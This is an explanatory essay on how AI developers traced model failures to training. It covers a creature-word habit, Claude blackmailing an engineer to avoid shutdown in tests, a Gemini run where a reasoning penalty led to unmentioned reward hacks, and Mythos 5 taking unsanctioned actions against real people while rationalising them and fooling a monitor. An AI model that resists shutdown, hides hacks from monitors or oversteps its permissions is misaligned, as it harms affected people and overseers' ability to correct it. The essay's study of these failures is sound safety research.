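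His team's change of direction is partly due to its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team made the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more by testing them on practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, which turned out to be largely false. The autoencoders were also poor at making a model forget chosen knowledge, though they were useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. The team now judges its work by progress on measurable tasks related to safety, but does not rule out that more ambitious projects could succeed with enough time.

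Some researchers think this gives up too much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's insides, the work that survives will be the work that performs best in those comparisons, which may not be the work that produces understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post complained that much of AI safety no longer aspires to solve misalignment. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

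ARC is instead searching for mechanistic explanations of neural networks. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director, who has just returned to the job, calls this search "an ambitious bet" and expects the organisation to grow rapidly.

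## Failures that developers have tried to explain

A company whose model misbehaves usually can't wait for a full explanation of how the model works, so it looks for something it can change, nearly always in the training. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK AI Security Institute all published detailed accounts of such investigations. The failures ranged from a funny verbal habit to actions against real people.

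| Failure | Proposed cause | Main evidence | When investigators identified the cause | Did a fix confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in ChatGPT's answers | A reward that favoured creature words | Comparing scores for similar answers | Months after the habit appeared | Not cleanly |
| Claude's blackmail in tests | Habits from pre-training that safety training did not replace | Retraining | After the tests | Several different fixes worked |
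| Gemini's unmentioned shortcuts | A penalty on written reasoning | A comparison run without the penalty | The penalty was a known fact about the run | Yes, on a small scale |
| Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions | Reasoning biased towards finishing the task | Replays with edited notes | Still uncertain | Newer models do better, but may recognise the test |

These are mainly selection explanations, about what training favoured or failed to discourage. Only the work on Mythos 5 also looked at activations, and the results were weak.

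### Goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit. In November 2025 users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked staff to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not look alarming at the time.

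Mentions of the creatures jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff noticed where they were concentrated. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, in which the model was instructed to be playful with language, accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often per response with this personality as in all other use.

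That is only a correlation. The instructions alone might have brought out the word, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI next looked at the reinforcement learning, using its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature answers higher in 76.2 percent of the data sets.

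A slight preference can have a large effect if training applies it many times. Suppose a word appears in one answer in 10,000, and each update multiplies its odds by 1.01. After 700 updates, it appears in about one answer in ten.

Comparing answers to the same task removes differences between tasks, but the answers may still differ in more than their mention of goblins. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. The goblins may therefore be a by-product, and they could return or other creatures could replace them for as long as the reward favoured that sort of playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answer and scoring it again would test this, but OpenAI does not report trying it.

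The habit also appeared without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. This is what we would expect if training had changed something that both conditions share. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. If training adds 1.1 to the score of "goblin" everywhere, its probability roughly triples wherever it was small, for example from 0.3 to 0.9 percent with the instructions and from 0.01 to 0.03 percent without them. Nobody has reported looking inside the model for such a change. (Emergent misalignment spreads beyond its training subject in a similar way.)

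OpenAI suspects that a feedback loop made the problem worse. Developers reuse some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a rewarded habit can end up in later training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

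OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It was released without a Nerdy option and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex forbidding talk of goblins and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

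The drop in March is weak evidence that the reward caused the habit, because withdrawing instructions that bring out a word would make the word rarer whatever the cause. The return of the goblins in GPT-5.5 is more informative because it shows that the habit didn't depend on those instructions. However, GPT-5.5 was probably exposed to both the reward and the recycled examples, so the return doesn't show which was responsible. A successor without goblins won't show this either, because OpenAI changed both at once, and filtering out a word should make it rarer wherever it came from. Training two small models that differed only in the reward would settle the question, but because the quirk was harmless, OpenAI had enough evidence to act without that experiment.

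### Blackmail in a fictional office

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers faced invented dilemmas at work. In the best-known one, a model that was about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account of the company's search for the cause. The longer version, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, starts from three possibilities:

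- The safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- Training aimed at other abilities had produced it as a side effect.
- The safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training.

Kutasov and colleagues think a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests the model worked as an agent and used tools such as email. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. It had probably learned how an AI behaves in these stories from science fiction, where many AIs behave badly.

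In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to a character called Claude, with less effect on other characters.

For the rest of the evidence, Anthropic put a smaller model through a reduced version of its later training, made up mainly of safety material. Misbehaviour fell slightly, then levelled off early. This is good evidence that the safety training was weak rather than harmful. The published runs are poor evidence about the training for other abilities, because their reinforcement learning used only exercises meant to reduce harm. Kutasov and colleagues still consider both of the other explanations unlikely.

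The developers tried to correct the behaviour by training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved well in scenarios much like the tests. This had surprisingly little effect. Transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its values before behaving well worked much better.

| What Anthropic added to the training | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 22% | 15% |
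| The same kind of scenarios, with reasons for the good behaviour | 22% | 3% |
| A larger set of those, about 85 million tokens | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's intended values, with stories of admirable AIs | 65% | 19% |

The first four rows give the average over three tests on Claude Sonnet 4, and the last row gives only the blackmail rate, from a separate experiment.

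In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Claude wrote the answers, then rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. The rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent without the rewriting and about 1 percent with it. The quality of the reasons evidently mattered more than how closely the data resembled the test.

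Kutasov and colleagues tested a technique that is almost a mirror image of inoculation prompting. They put an instruction to stop at nothing in front of examples of very good behaviour, and this reduced misbehaviour more than the same examples did without the instruction. Inoculation prompting changes the model less because it makes bad behaviour less surprising, whereas this instruction makes good behaviour more surprising and so presumably changes the model more.

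### Whether a cure identifies the cause

The fact that stories about good AIs helped does not show that the science fiction was to blame. Suppose the two-parameter model from earlier sections should output 6, from w1 = 2 and w2 = 3, but a fault has changed w1 to 1, so the output is 3. Raising w2 to 6 restores the correct output, even though the fault was in w1.

The advice data did about as well as anything Anthropic tried, although it was not designed to change how the model predicts an AI in a story will behave. When treatments aimed at different causes all work, the success of any one is weak evidence for the cause it targets. The experiment with stories is more relevant because it altered the suspected cause directly. In its simplest form, Anthropic added 14 million tokens of fiction to the training of an otherwise identical model, and misbehaviour fell significantly, even though the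 stories were not about blackmail. This shows that training text about AIs affects what a model does in these tests. Showing that fiction about bad AIs caused the original blackmail would require removing that fiction from the pre-training data and training again. That would be expensive for a large model but possible for a small one, and Kutasov and colleagues do not report doing it.

The developers say they don't fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than conversations with the same content. They are also unsure whether the stories need to show psychologically healthy characters or just kind ones.

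An informal post by the interpretability team at another company, Google DeepMind, gives some support to the idea that pre-training matters so much. It describes an experiment that applied only supervised fine-tuning to a pre-trained Gemini model. Most of the properties relevant to safety seemed to come from the combination of pre-training and fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this, and warns that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

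Training may also remove a symptom without fixing the underlying fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the tests, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call training on something close to a test risky because it makes the test less useful as a warning. They therefore prefer the advice data, which also improved the model's behaviour on a broader audit. Even so, a later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes AI agents in simulated workplaces that altered records or hid a change to code.

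### A penalty on written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have other models read it, to catch bad behaviour such as reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

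Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any released model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words to do with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually go with hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

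These figures measure different things, but they can be combined. If the 26 percent is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61 percent drop must therefore have come from the model writing less about its hacks, or about hacking in general, rather than from its leaving hacks out altogether. Someone who judged the run by the wording alone would have thought that hacking was falling steeply.

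A small example shows why training would have this effect. Suppose a hack that passes the tests earns 1 point, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average because it sometimes fails. A grader deducts 0.8 when it detects a hack, which it does only if the reasoning mentions one.

| Answer | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hack, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.2 |
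| Hack, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, hacks that the model doesn't mention score best, so the updates make them more probable. This can happen without the model trying to deceive the grader. Without the penalty, training favours mentioned and unmentioned hacks equally, so it doesn't push the model to mention fewer of them.

In a similar Google run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is the best-supported of the four explanations because investigators knew of a specific difference in the training, and the effect did not appear where that difference was absent. However, the evidence is a comparison of two small runs, and the explanation is purely one of selection. Google's figures do not show whether the model was still working out its hacks internally or had learned to produce them without anything like a plan.

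Google already had a policy against this sort of training. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that it does not train against its monitors. The commentary suggests that indirect pressure may also make reasoning harder to monitor. This could happen because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so penalising the content of the answer could also change the content of the reasoning.

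### Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on October 23 alongside the institute's own inquiry.

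Anthropic had already changed its mind about some similar incidents in its own tests. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it withdrew this explanation. The models had plenty of evidence that they were on the real internet, and Anthropic now thought their reasoning was biased towards ignoring it. The company also said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

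Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the belief experimentally in the institute's inquiry, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A model cannot keep the whole record of a long task in view, so it periodically replaces the record with a summary and works from that. The researchers took a summary from just before the harmful step and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the situation. For each model, they ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added information.

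With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that carrying on would be harmful and outside its task. But when it was left to work, it carried on in every run, even with all 16 facts. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to, it carried on in only three of 25 runs. It responded far better to a prohibition than to facts that should have led it to the same conclusion.

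The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the person was simulated. One was that the clock showed 2026, which was the current year. All the arguments supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

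The two organisations suggest several causes, with varying confidence:

| Candidate cause | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning biased towards finishing the task | Bad arguments that all favour continuing | AISI thinks it likely, and Anthropic reached a similar view of its own incidents |
| Safety training that carries over to answering questions but not to long tasks | The gap between what the model said and what it did | AISI thinks it possible, but could not examine the training |
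| Training that favoured convenient conclusions when they helped to finish a task | The direction of the errors | AISI calls it a hypothesis with indirect evidence |
| "Momentum" once a plan is under way | Warnings worked before the plan began and hardly at all afterwards | Anthropic measured the pattern in replays |
| Reward hacking learned in flawed exercises | A model deliberately trained to hack rewards behaved worse in a related simulation | Anthropic suspects it, as the main reason why some models are worse than others |

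The evidence for momentum comes from Anthropic's replays of the incident. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, added to the model's notes before it began, cut the share of replays in which it went ahead from 83 to 13 percent. Once it had begun, it stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when researchers added explicit evidence that the people were real. Anthropic thinks the model took its approach to be sound because of its own progress notes.

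"Momentum" describes when the model stops responding to evidence, but not why. Other results also suggest that the accumulated notes matter. For one of the earlier incidents, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. But the notes cannot be the whole cause. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models went ahead in 0 to 13 percent of replays from the same point, compared with 83 percent for Mythos 5. Something in Mythos 5's weights must make it more susceptible.

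Anthropic searched its training records, going back to the Claude 4 models, and found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the exercises were not directly rewarding it. This is some evidence against the institute's hypothesis that training favoured convenient conclusions, but it isn't decisive, because a reward could also maintain a habit the model already had from an earlier stage. Adding more safety exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but as with the blackmail, the success of a fix is only weak evidence about the cause.

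Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's activations added little. In one of the earlier incidents, it weakly suggested that the model sometimes wrote with more confidence than its internal state indicated.

Anthropic's newer models seem to have improved. The institute built 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model attempted the most serious unsanctioned step.

| Developer | Model | Runs with the most serious step |
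|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

This is not good evidence that Anthropic's changes to training worked, because Mythos 5 wrote in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in a test of alignment, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because it usually wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, not because it judged the action harmful, so its figure of zero is less reassuring.

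The rates also depend on the test. Anthropic ran its own simulation of this kind of incident, in which an automated examiner tried to draw out bad behaviour, and counted several kinds of severe action. By that measure, Opus 5 misbehaved in 31 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent and Mythos 5 in 82 percent. Both organisations found Mythos 5 to be much the worst, but their results differ widely on how safe its successors are.

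Biased reasoning also makes later investigations harder. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would not have caught Mythos 5 in the earlier incident, because the model's arguments convinced the monitor that everything was simulated. The reasoning mentioned the bad behaviour and excused it, unlike in Google's run, where the reasoning left it out.

### Forecasting traits before training

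Developers could sometimes find such faults before training produces them, using existing methods. OpenAI's check on the Nerdy reward required only the reward and some pairs of answers, so the company could have run it before using the reward. The difficulty is knowing which word to check. If OpenAI tested 10,000 harmless words, and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it would get about 500 false alarms. After ruling those out, it would still have to guess which of the remaining preferences were strong enough to spread, and whether anyone would object to them.

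Developers can have models read the data, so reading it is no longer the main obstacle. In September Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. That search had a definite target, whereas a developer who reads training data to forecast a model's character has to decide which of countless patterns matter. Work such as the data debugging that Goodfire, an interpretability company, introduced in June 2026 aims to identify those patterns.

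Developers' intuitions about data are not very reliable. Kutasov and colleagues expected that thousands of examples of good behaviour in near-copies of a test would mostly fix the behaviour, but the examples barely helped. The researchers did improve results by adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises, although the model never needed the tools. Google DeepMind's team was also surprised by which stage of training gave Gemini its safety properties. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data in which a careful reader would find no sign of it.

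Small trial runs are a more promising basis for forecasts. Kutasov and colleagues trained a series of models on different mixtures of documents about the constitution, and found that scores on a quiz about it were a good predictor of how often a model would resort to blackmail. A developer could therefore use a cheap quiz to choose between mixtures before paying for a large run. The relationship might not hold for a very different mixture, and a model could presumably learn to pass the quiz without behaving any better.

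A quiz of this kind can detect only traits that someone has thought to measure. Before the incidents with Mythos 5, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has now added such an exercise to the tests it runs before each release.
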